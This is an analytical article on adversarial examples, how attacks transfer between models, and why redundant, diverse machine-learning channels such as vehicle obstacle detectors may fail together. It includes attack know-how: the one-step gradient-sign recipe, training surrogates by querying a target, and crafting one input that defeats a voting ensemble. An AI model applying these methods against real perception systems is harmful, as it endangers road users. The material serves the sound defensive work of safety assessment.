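# Transferable adversarial examples and the case for redundant machine-learning components

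## Redundancy, common-mode failure and adversarial examples

Redundancy means giving the same job to two or more components so that the system survives the failure of one. Safety engineers call each such component, together with its own input path and output, a channel. Familiar examples are hardware, such as a second pump or a third flight computer. A spare helps only if it keeps working when the original fails. A flood that disables both pumps causes a common-mode failure, in which several channels fail together from one cause or on one input. Engineers guard against this by deliberately making the channels different, which they call diversity.

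Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming as the software counterpart to redundant hardware. Separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system votes on the outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the benefit as "entirely contingent on fault independence".

Engineers now build channels out of trained models. An attacker can compute an input that makes a trained model fail, which is not possible with a pump, and an input computed against one model often works on another that the attacker has never had access to.

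### Rules for combining channels

A vehicle might have two obstacle detectors, one running a neural network on camera images and the other running a different network on data from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A demand is an occasion when an obstacle lies ahead and the vehicle must respond. A rule combines the two outputs into one decision. The number of detectors an attacker must fool depends on that rule and on the attacker's goal, which may be to hide a real obstacle or to make the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

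Three voting rules appear in Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, a study of image detectors in a driving simulator. Affirmative voting keeps every object that any detector reports, consensus voting keeps those that at least half of them report, and unanimous voting keeps only those that all of them report. A designer can also reject: the system accepts an answer on which all channels agree and otherwise hands over to the driver or stops. Or it can average the detectors' scores and compare the mean with a threshold. For *n* channels the attacker's task looks like this:

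| Rule | Channels to fool to hide an obstacle | Channels to fool to cause false braking |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if any channel detects | all *n* | 1 |
| Majority vote (*n* odd) | (*n* + 1)/2 | (*n* + 1)/2 |
| Brake only if all channels detect | 1 | all *n* |
| Unanimity, with rejection on disagreement | all *n*; fooling fewer triggers the fallback | all *n*; fooling fewer triggers the fallback |
| Average of scores | from 1 to *n*, depending on the scores | from 1 to *n*, depending on the scores |

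Majority voting is of little use with two detectors. A strict majority requires both to report and an "at least half" rule requires only one, so voting is equivalent to an AND or an OR rule. Systems therefore commonly use a two-out-of-three arrangement, in which an attacker must fool two detectors either to suppress a real detection or to cause a false one.

Averaging offers the least predictable protection. Suppose both detectors score a pedestrian at 0.9 and the vehicle brakes when the mean exceeds 0.5. An attacker who lowers the camera detector's score to 0.05 brings the mean to 0.475, and the vehicle doesn't brake even though the other detector's score is still 0.9. With three detectors at 0.9, lowering one score to zero leaves a mean of 0.6, and the vehicle still brakes.

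No voting rule can correct an error that all the detectors make. Nagao and Machida therefore use the share of detections that at least one channel gets right as an upper bound on the reliability of any combination. An attacker who fools every channel with one input therefore defeats every combination in the table.

### The diversity argument

The case for adding a second, different detector is a short chain of claims:

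1. Each detector misses an obstacle on about one demand in a thousand, a rate low enough to be useful and high enough to measure.
2. The detectors differ in sensor, architecture and training data.
3. Detectors that differ fail for different reasons, so a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely.
4. The vehicle brakes if either detector reports an obstacle, so it fails only when both miss.
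5. The vehicle therefore fails on 0.001 × 0.001 of demands, or one in a million.

The multiplication is valid, since the probability that both detectors miss an obstacle equals the probability that the camera misses it times the probability that the lidar-radar detector misses it given that the camera has. But an engineer can use 0.001 for the second factor only by assuming independence, meaning that a miss by one detector makes a miss by the other no more likely. If the lidar-radar detector in fact missed half of the obstacles that the camera missed, the vehicle would fail once in two thousand demands. The second detector would then have halved the failure rate instead of reducing it a thousandfold.

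Much of the appeal of redundancy is that multiplying failure probabilities reduces the testing needed. Weast (2020), writing for the chipmaker Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, starts from a human driver's chance of causing an injury accident in an hour, about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Two independent sensing systems that each failed at that rate would both fail in the same hour with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Similarly, two subsystems that each run 10,000 hours between failures would together run 100 million hours between failures, and a fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate the 10,000 hours for each subsystem in a few months.

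The driver-assistance company Mobileye built two complete self-driving systems on this reasoning, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar only. In Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), chief executive Amnon Shashua compares them to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket and asks for the probability "that they both crash simultaneously". The company expected to need tens of thousands of hours of validation data instead of millions.

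*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives a more careful version of the argument. It replaces strict independence with a weaker condition, that the rate at which two subsystems fail together is at most *c* times the product of their separate failure rates, for some constant *c*. If *c* is small, most of the saving remains. Engineers still need evidence that the condition holds, and that evidence has to come from joint failures, the rare events that the argument was meant to spare them from collecting.

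Diversity reduces shared mistakes on ordinary images. In the simulator study, the pair of detectors with the least overlap in errors had different architectures, and at least one of the two was right on about 93% of detections. For two detectors from the YOLO family, the figure was about 84%. This supports the inference that different detectors fail on different inputs, but only to a degree and only when nobody has tampered with the inputs.

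The boldest recent statement of the argument comes from distributed computing. Byzantine fault tolerance methods keep a group of computers in agreement while some of them send wrong or malicious messages. To tolerate *f* faulty machines, the group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members, and 2*f* + 1 of them must agree before it acts. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose running AI models the same way, a pattern they sum up as "redundancy + agreement = safety". They want four models that differ in architecture, training data and supplier to receive the same input, with the system acting once three agree.

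In their example, a car with five decision modules encounters an object on the road. Four modules classify it as a plastic bag and one as a person, so the car drives on, which is the right decision because the fifth module is faulty. If that module were right, the same vote would make the car hit a pedestrian.

The theorem also assumes an adversary who takes over up to *f* machines and makes them send false messages, whereas an attacker with an adversarial image takes over none. The design sends the image to all the models, and each model it fools follows the protocol and reports its own wrong answer. In the four-model system, fooling two models blocks any decision, and fooling three in the same way determines the result. deVadoss and Artzt concede that if one fault can flip more than *f* modules, "the guarantee is void". Their remedy is design diversity, so the guarantee again depends on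 the independence premise.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency adds that the altered input stays similar to the original under some measure of distance. The perturbation budget is the stated limit on that distance. Without a budget, an attack result means little, because the attacker could replace a picture of a pedestrian with a picture of an empty road.

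The most common budget for images, the max-norm budget, lets no pixel change by more than a small amount ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe for spending it. The attacker computes, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the model's error, and then moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

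η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, η the change made to the image, θ the model's parameters and J the error that training minimises. With ε set to 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the method changed a well-known network's label for a photograph.

Researchers score such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of inputs the model handled correctly before the attack that it gets wrong afterward. The error rate instead covers all inputs, including those the model already got wrong. If a detector is right on 900 of 1,000 images and an attack flips 450 of those, the success rate is 50% and the error rate is 55%. Many early papers report only the error rate, so their numbers are not exactly comparable with later ones.

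### What the attacker has to work with

The recipe above needs the gradient, and therefore the model's parameters. An attack that uses them is a white-box attack. NIST describes this setting as a test against worst-case adversaries, but it is more plausible for cars than that suggests. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that an attacker can buy or rent the vehicle and reverse-engineer its perception software, or pick a vehicle that runs open-source code. An attacker who knows the internals of both detectors can search for one input that defeats both, which is a joint attack. An adaptive attack also accounts for the voting rule or any other defence in place.

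Other attackers can only submit inputs and observe labels or confidence scores, as any customer of an online image-recognition service can, and adjust the input until the answer changes. An attacker who can observe only whether the vehicle brakes gets less information, because the combined decision does not reveal what each detector reported.

An attacker may also prepare adversarial examples on a surrogate, a model the attacker can inspect, and use them against a different target. This depends on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes two ways to get a surrogate. The attacker can train a model on separately collected data, or can query the target and train a model to imitate its answers. The better the imitation, the more likely the attack is to transfer. Query and surrogate attacks usually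 count as black-box attacks, while attacks that use partial knowledge of the target, such as its architecture but not its parameters, are gray-box.

The surrogate attacker matters most for a redundant system. Someone without access to the vehicle's models would have little chance of fooling even one detector if attacks did not transfer, but if they transfer well, one input prepared on a surrogate model may fool enough detectors to change the outcome of the vote.

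### How researchers noticed transfer, 2013–2016

Transfer was discovered along with adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained small networks on each. Attacks that used the smallest distortion needed to fool their source network rarely transferred. A network trained on the other half misclassified only 5.9% of one such set. When the researchers enlarged the distortion by about 40%, error rates across the two halves rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of the same size caused error rates under 3%. The next year Goodfellow and colleagues found that models that misclassify the same adversarial example often give the same wrong answer. When a deep network and a much simpler softmax classifier both erred, their answers matched 84.6% of the time. Such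 agreement undermines voting and any other scheme that treats disagreement as the warning sign. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, then showed transfer between different techniques, such as logistic regression and decision trees, and used surrogates trained on 800 queries to attack models hosted by Amazon and Google.

Two of these early papers also tested combining several models as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks that differed only in their random starting points and training order. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on examples designed to fool the whole group and 87.9% on examples designed to fool a single member. The twelve networks shared a design and a training set, so this was a weak test of diversity. Papernot and colleagues took a majority vote among five different techniques, all trained on the same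 digits, and examples made against the logistic regression model alone misled the vote up to 44.14% of the time. This is lower than 87.9%, though the two experiments used different attack settings, and it is still far higher than multiplying the models' individual failure rates would predict.

### The independence premise in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. Its main claim is about the whole system, for instance that a vehicle will hit a stationary obstacle no more than once in a given number of encounters. Narrower claims support the main claim, and test results, design documents and analyses support the narrower claims. The independence premise is an intermediate step, used to derive the system's failure rate from the measured failure rates of single channels.

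*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's framework for its first "eyes-off" driving system, which operates in motorway traffic jams. In its worked example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar channel, and brakes when two of the three detect a pedestrian. In an illustrative sample of 1,000 encounters, the channels miss zero, one and two pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, the paper estimates their failure probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. It assumes independence "in this first analysis" because the sensors work on different principles, and multiplies the probabilities to get a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the two-of-three vote. Testing the combined system without examining its individual channels would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same number, so the independence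 assumption replaces about 99,000 test encounters.

The assumption that failures are independent can enter less visibly, through a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to derive a system's failure from the failures of its parts. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), an emergency braking function relies on one learned sign detector that processes a run of images, and a voting gate combines the responses. The analysis treats each missed image as a random failure with a constant probability. The redundancy comes from running the same model on successive images, and a tampered sign would be present in every one.

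Werling and colleagues train the three channels on independent datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely, and in a later step they model shared influences. For example, rain shortens the distance at which the vehicle detects an obstacle and also lengthens its braking distance, so treating the two effects as independent would understate the risk. A fleet of cars can record how often it rains, but an input that someone computes to defeat two channels has no such frequency, and a thousand ordinary encounters provide almost no information about it.

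## Probability models and software experiments on independent failure

Software gave engineers their first good chance to test the independence premise, because many people can write programs for the same job and a computer can run them all on the same inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported such a test. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment, and the cases differed between programs so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

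Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. Having different teachers did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of them, although it failed only 936 times in total. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have shared none.

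Some of these failures came from shared misunderstandings. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs that the second failed on. But a shared mistake did not always cause many shared failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds, and this fault made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

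The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, mostly written by people with less than a year of professional experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. Knight and Leveson warned that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, but they did not reject it.

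### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some demands are harder than others for everybody.

Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on demand x, if someone picks the program at random from all those that programmers might write for the job. Later work calls θ the difficulty function. The joint failure rate of two programs follows in four steps:

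1. One program's failure rate is the average of θ(x) over the demands that arise in use, written E[θ].
2. Now pick two programs separately. On a fixed demand x each fails with probability θ(x), and because the picks are separate, both fail with probability θ(x)².
3. Averaging over demands gives a joint failure rate of E[θ²].
4. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

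P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence implies. The second cannot be negative, so on average separately developed programs fail together at least as often as independence implies. The two rates are equal only if all demands are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Making the programs better does not by itself make them independent, because independence depends on how much the difficulty varies from one demand to another.

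Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, with θ = 0.1, and that the other 99% have θ = 0.0001.

- The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011.
- Independence implies a joint rate of 0.0011², or about 1.2 in a million.
- The actual joint rate is 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001², or about 100 in a million.

Assuming independence underestimates the joint failure rate by a factor of 83. Almost all joint failures happen on the hard 1% of demands. When the first program fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the second also fails about 9% of the time, compared with 0.11% averaged over all demands. Adding the second program therefore reduces the failure rate about elevenfold, compared with about 900-fold if failures were independent.

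The factor of 83 corresponds to the constant *c* in the weaker form of the self-driving argument, which allows the joint failure rate to exceed the product of the individual rates by a fixed multiple. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes estimating a similar number for pairs of AI models in which one writes code and the other looks for flaws in it. This number, the coincident-failure ratio, equals 1 when the two models fail independently.

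Voting does not remove the problem of correlated failures. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail, for an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Bringing the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but takes seventeen under the model. If more than half of all programs fail on some inputs, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on those inputs.

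The result describes the average pair. Two particular programs may never fail on the same input, so a designer could do better than the average by choosing the pair well.

### Two methods with different weaknesses

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to cover deliberate diversity. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, sets out both versions. If one team uses development method A and the other uses method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint rate becomes

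P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance measures whether the same demands are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

Suppose the numbers are the same as in the last example, but the 1% of demands that are hard for method A are different from the 1% that are hard for method B. Each program still fails on about 0.11% of demands. But whenever one has θ = 0.1, the other has θ = 0.0001, so the joint failure rate falls to about 0.21 in a million. Independent failures would give a joint rate nearly six times as high, and two programs from the same method would give one almost 500 times as high.

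So diversity can do better than independence, but using two methods does not guarantee independence. The gain in the example depends entirely on the two hard sets being different, and an engineer would need evidence that they are.

### How much a second program has helped

Estimating a difficulty function takes far more than 27 programs. Van der Meulen found enough on the Online Judge, a website that sets programming problems and marks submitted solutions. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 programs for one problem and then 89,402 programs for 60 problems. They considered pairs of programs, where a pair fails only when both programs fail.

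Van der Meulen found that failures were close to independent for unreliable programs, but for reliable programs, adding a second one cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100 on average. This fits the model because crude mistakes vary from person to person, while the mistakes left in a good program tend to occur where the problem is hard. The gain therefore falls furthest short of independence for reliable programs, where engineers most want to multiply failure rates. If each program fails once in 10,000 demands, independence would give a joint failure rate of one in 100 million, but a hundredfold gain gives only one in a million.

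Writing the two programs in different languages helped only a little more. Van der Meulen compared C, C++ and Pascal and found that Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes in simple counting loops, while C and C++ programmers made many. Otherwise the types of fault did not differ significantly.

These were small exercises by volunteers, so the hundredfold figure does not carry over to industrial systems, let alone neural networks. It does show that redundancy can bring a large benefit even when failures are correlated.

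The same pattern appeared when AI systems replaced the programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 69 combinations of coding agent, underlying model and language, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with 2.7 expected.

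Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and from different suppliers. The researchers compared 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

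The researchers also formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far for N-version programming with coding agents, but the averages need some care because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so the 10,296 groups with at least two of them could not fail. Voting did not help when most of a group made the shared geometry mistake, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

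Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a broader set of tasks, with twelve models writing solutions to 224 contest problems in five languages. A vote among five solutions raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the fraction dropped below 30% when one model wrote all the solutions. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt. This is mild evidence for building redundant channels from different trained models rather than relying on any other kind of variety.

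All these experiments studied failures common enough to count. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

### From random demands to chosen demands

Every joint failure rate so far is an average over demands that arise by chance, so E[θ²] weights each demand by how often it occurs. Those weights no longer apply when an attacker chooses the demand.

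For two channels A and B, let F_A be the set of demands on which A fails and F_B the set on which B fails. A system that needs only one working channel fails on the demands that are in both sets. In ordinary use, its failure rate is the probability that a random demand falls in this overlap. An attacker needs only one demand in the overlap that they can produce. The demands they can produce depend on the perturbation budget and on factors such as physical access to the road.

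A small average joint failure rate does not show whether there is a demand that defeats both channels. In the earlier favourable example, two development methods had different hard demands and a joint failure rate of 0.210 in a million. If one demand in a billion defeated every program from either method, the joint rate would rise to 0.211 in a million. A test of a million random demands would have about one chance in a thousand of including such a demand, but an attacker who could produce one would defeat both channels every time. Making these demands rarer would lower the average further without reducing that attacker's success rate.

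An attacker can also do well with much less knowledge. In the first example, where both programs found the same 1% of demands hard, the attacker needs to know only which demands are hard. Submitting just those raises the chance of a joint failure from one in 10,000 to one in 100. If attempts are easy to make and failed ones have no consequences, the attacker can expect to succeed in about a hundred tries against an average pair.

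In the coding-agent experiment, the shared geometry mistake caused failures on only about 0.04% of random inputs. But someone who read one of the faulty Rust programs could work out which triangles it mishandles and write an input that makes it fail. The same input would probably also make a Python program written by a different company's model fail, even if the attacker had never seen that program, just as an adversarial example prepared on a surrogate model can fool a different model.

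For trained models, θ(x) is the share of all the models someone might train for the job that get input x wrong. An ordinary photograph of a pedestrian may have a tiny θ, but adversarial changes can produce a nearby image with a much higher one. Because that image almost never occurs in normal driving, it adds almost nothing to any joint failure rate measured on the road.

This also changes the diversity argument's multiplication of 0.001 by 0.001. If the attacker has designed an image that fools the camera detector, the first factor is 1. The second is the chance that the other detector also fails on that image, which researchers try to measure in transfer experiments. Engineers measured the second detector's 0.001 failure rate on ordinary images, so it is not an estimate of that chance.

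### What diversity still costs an attacker

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probability is the right way to describe even deliberate attacks, because the owner of a system doesn't know which attack will come, when it will come or whether it will work. They treat probability as a strength of belief, since many attacks are one-off events with no useful frequency. They accept that intrusions differ from accidental failures in an important way. Once intruders discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the time until the first successful intrusion is a more useful measure than a steady failure rate.

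They apply the covariance equation to two intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of attack on a network, with attacks in place of demands. Because the equation needs the miss rate for every possible attack, which nobody can know, they suggest measuring by type of attack. Suppose the results look like this, and that within each type the two detectors miss attacks independently:

| Type of attack | Share of attacks | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
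|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 49.5% | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Type 2 | 49.5% | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Type 3 | 1% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Each detector alone misses about 31% of attacks, so if their failures were independent, both would miss about 9.7%. They both miss only 1.4% on average, because each is strong where the other is weak. But attackers control the shares in the second column, as Littlewood and Strigini note, and if they all switch to type 3, the pair misses 81%. A designer needs the table, not just the averages, to see this weakness and know which type of attack to work on next.

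Independence within each type is also an assumption. Littlewood and Strigini justify it only where at least one detector has practically the same miss rate for every attack of that type. An attacker who searches within a type for an attack that both detectors miss breaks this assumption.

Their paper separates three ways of pursuing diversity. With separation, designers isolate the channels from common causes of failure and can at best hope for independence. With forced diversity, they make the channels differently, for example with different algorithms, which can reduce the correlation between failures. With tailored diversity, they know which threats are likely to get past one channel and choose the other to be strong against those. Most of the security proposals they reviewed relied on separation or forced diversity, in the hope that the channels would differ in useful ways. Adding a second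 detector with a different architecture usually relies on the same hope.

Redundancy can still increase the effort an attack takes, by an amount that depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which tell computers where to begin looking up web addresses and can cover for one another. Physically attacking all 13 takes close to 13 times the effort of attacking one, and the same is true of guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each. But if all the servers run software with the same hidden flaw, an attacker who has broken into one can break into the other twelve with almost no extra effort. And if one corrupted server can mislead the rest, having more servers gives the attacker more places to start.

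Some evidence suggests that diversity helps against real malicious inputs. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes a system that sent suspicious files to several different antivirus engines. It detected 98% of 7,220 malware samples and did better than a single engine in 35% of cases. This is a useful gain against malware already in circulation, but much of that malware presumably came from people who had never heard of the system. Someone who knew which engines it used could test a new file against all of them before releasing it.

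The corresponding measure for two obstacle detectors is how much extra work an attacker who can already fool the first must do to find one input that fools both. If the detectors share a weakness, as the servers with the same software flaw do, that extra work may be close to zero, even if the two rarely fail together in ordinary traffic.

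## Theories of why attacks transfer between models

How much harder a second detector makes an attack depends on why an attack made for one model also works on another. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each suggests a different thing for an engineer to vary between the two detectors: the random starting point of training (the seed), the architecture, the training data or the sensor.

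### Two linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and labels the image "pedestrian" if the total is positive. Its weights form a vector in a space with one dimension per pixel. The shortest change to the image that lowers the total by a given amount is in the direction opposite to this vector. If a second classifier's weight vector has the same length and lies at an angle θ to the first, the same change lowers the second classifier's total by cos θ times as much.

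Suppose two linear classifiers have weight vectors of length 1, separated by an angle θ, and both give an image of a pedestrian a score of 1. An attacker who knows only the first classifier moves the image a distance of 2 in the direction opposite that classifier's weight vector. The first classifier's score falls to −1, and the second's becomes 1 − 2 cos θ.

| Angle between weight vectors | Second classifier's score after the attack | Distance needed to fool both, knowing only the first | Distance needed to fool both, knowing both |
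|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | −0.73 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| 60° | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.15 |
| 80° | 0.65 | 5.76 | 1.31 |
| 90° | 1.00 | impossible | 1.41 |
| 120° | 2.00 | impossible | 2.00 |

As the angle between two classifiers' gradients grows, an attack built on one must move the input quickly increasing distances to fool the other, and at 90° it stops transferring. Beyond 90°, it makes the second classifier more confident in the right answer. An attacker who knows both classifiers can instead move the input in a direction between the two gradients. Even when the gradients are perpendicular, fooling both classifiers this way takes only 41% more distance than fooling one. Some designers train ensembles with a penalty on aligned gradients, which increases the angle. This can block an attacker who relies on a surrogate model while barely slowing one who attacks all the classifiers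 jointly.

If the angle between two models' directions were left to chance, it would be close to 90°. In the 784 dimensions of a 28 × 28 image, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, so an attack would need roughly 28 times the distance to transfer. Attacks transfer far more easily than that, so something in training must pull separate models toward similar directions.

### Gradient size, alignment and variance

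Neural networks are not linear, but for a small enough change to the image their loss (the error that training minimises) behaves almost as if they were, with the gradient in place of the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use this to estimate how much an attack made on a surrogate raises the target's loss. For a budget ε on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images,

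Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where ‖∇ℓ‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. An attacker who has the target itself gets cos θ = 1, so the cosine is the share of the white-box damage that carries over. With a budget of 2, a gradient of length 3 and a cosine of 0.4, the loss rises by 2.4 instead of 6.

A third quantity, the variance of the surrogate's loss, matters because attackers take many steps and the formula describes only one. The variance is how much the loss on the same altered image would change if the surrogate were retrained on fresh samples of data. If it is high, the attacker has probably found a weakness peculiar to that surrogate, and the attack is less likely to transfer.

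Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images, using several learning methods and a simple and a complex version of each. Simple versions had smaller gradients and were harder to attack than complex versions of the same method. They also made better surrogates on average. Attacks were about as effective when the surrogate was trained on a fifth as much data. When the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned, transferred attacks did a larger share of the damage that a white-box attack would do, as the formula implies.

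Even random forests, a very different kind of model that combines many decision trees and has no gradient to follow, failed on small changes prepared against other models. One tree told the digits apart by checking whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. In a second test, on Android malware, the attacker could change at most 30 of 5,000 features. The forests were much more robust there, because so few changes rarely affected every tree. So the protection from a different design can depend on how much the attacker can change.

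Computing the cosine requires the target's gradient, which an attacker usually does not have, but the engineer who owns both channels can compute it without running any attack. However, a small cosine on a set of test images is weak evidence of independence, since the formula is local and does not account for an attacker who searches for one change that hurts both channels.

### Shared adversarial subspaces

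The formula gives the single best direction, but an attacker who can change the input by more than the minimum can use many others. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions fool a model. Under the same linear approximation, an attacker who can move the input *m* times the distance needed along the gradient has up to *m*² such directions, or 25 at five times the distance, as long as the input has that many dimensions. These directions span a subspace, and the more dimensions two models' subspaces have, the more likely they are to overlap.

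One experiment used two fully connected networks of different depths, trained on handwritten digits. On average, there were 44.28 directions in which changing an image fooled the source network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random changes drawn from the space these directions span fooled the source in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. The changes allowed were large, up to a distance of 5 from the original image, which is equivalent to altering every pixel by about 18% of its full range.

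Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and are the usual choice for photographs, shared much less. The researchers found an average of 15.18 directions on the source, and only 2.24 of them transferred. Random changes from the source's subspace still fooled the target in 63% of cases, so an attacker doesn't need much overlap.

They also measured how far apart different models' class boundaries are. In the direction of an attack, the source network's boundary lay an average of 1.64 from the image, and an undefended second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, increased this gap to 0.63. Even then, a change of about 2.3 would typically cross both boundaries, which helps explain why the attacks of Szegedy and colleagues transferred much better once they enlarged the distortions.

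An attacker may not need a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models trained to tell 3s from 7s by shifting each image toward the average image of the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a deep network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The attack used only the data, so hiding the models would not have prevented it.

The same paper also gives an example in which attacks do not transfer. The researchers trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixels, on the 3s and 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two central pixels so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. No linear model can use this pattern, but the quadratic model can detect it perfectly from the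 product of the two pixels. After retraining, both models were still easy to fool, but attacks made for the linear model did not work on the quadratic model, and flipping the sign of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic model.

To fool both channels at once, the attacker had to combine the two changes. So attacks don't transfer between two channels that rely on different signals, but an attacker who knows both signals can combine the attacks. The paper describes a thought experiment in which two models each see a different part of the input. Attacks made on one would not transfer to the other, but attacks made on a surrogate that sees the whole input should still work on both.

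### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the shared directions to the training data. They call a pattern useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker alters the image within the budget. Some useful patterns are not robust. People cannot see them, but models learn them because ordinary training rewards anything that improves accuracy.

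The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this data and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When they instead altered and relabelled every image of a class to match the same wrong class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, the new network still got 43.7% right. The tiny alterations must therefore carry real information about the classes.

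To connect this with transfer, they trained five architectures on the version with fixed wrong classes, which was made with the network ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from this data were also more vulnerable, when trained normally, to attacks transferred from ResNet-50. Five architectures is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with models sharing attacks because they share fragile features.

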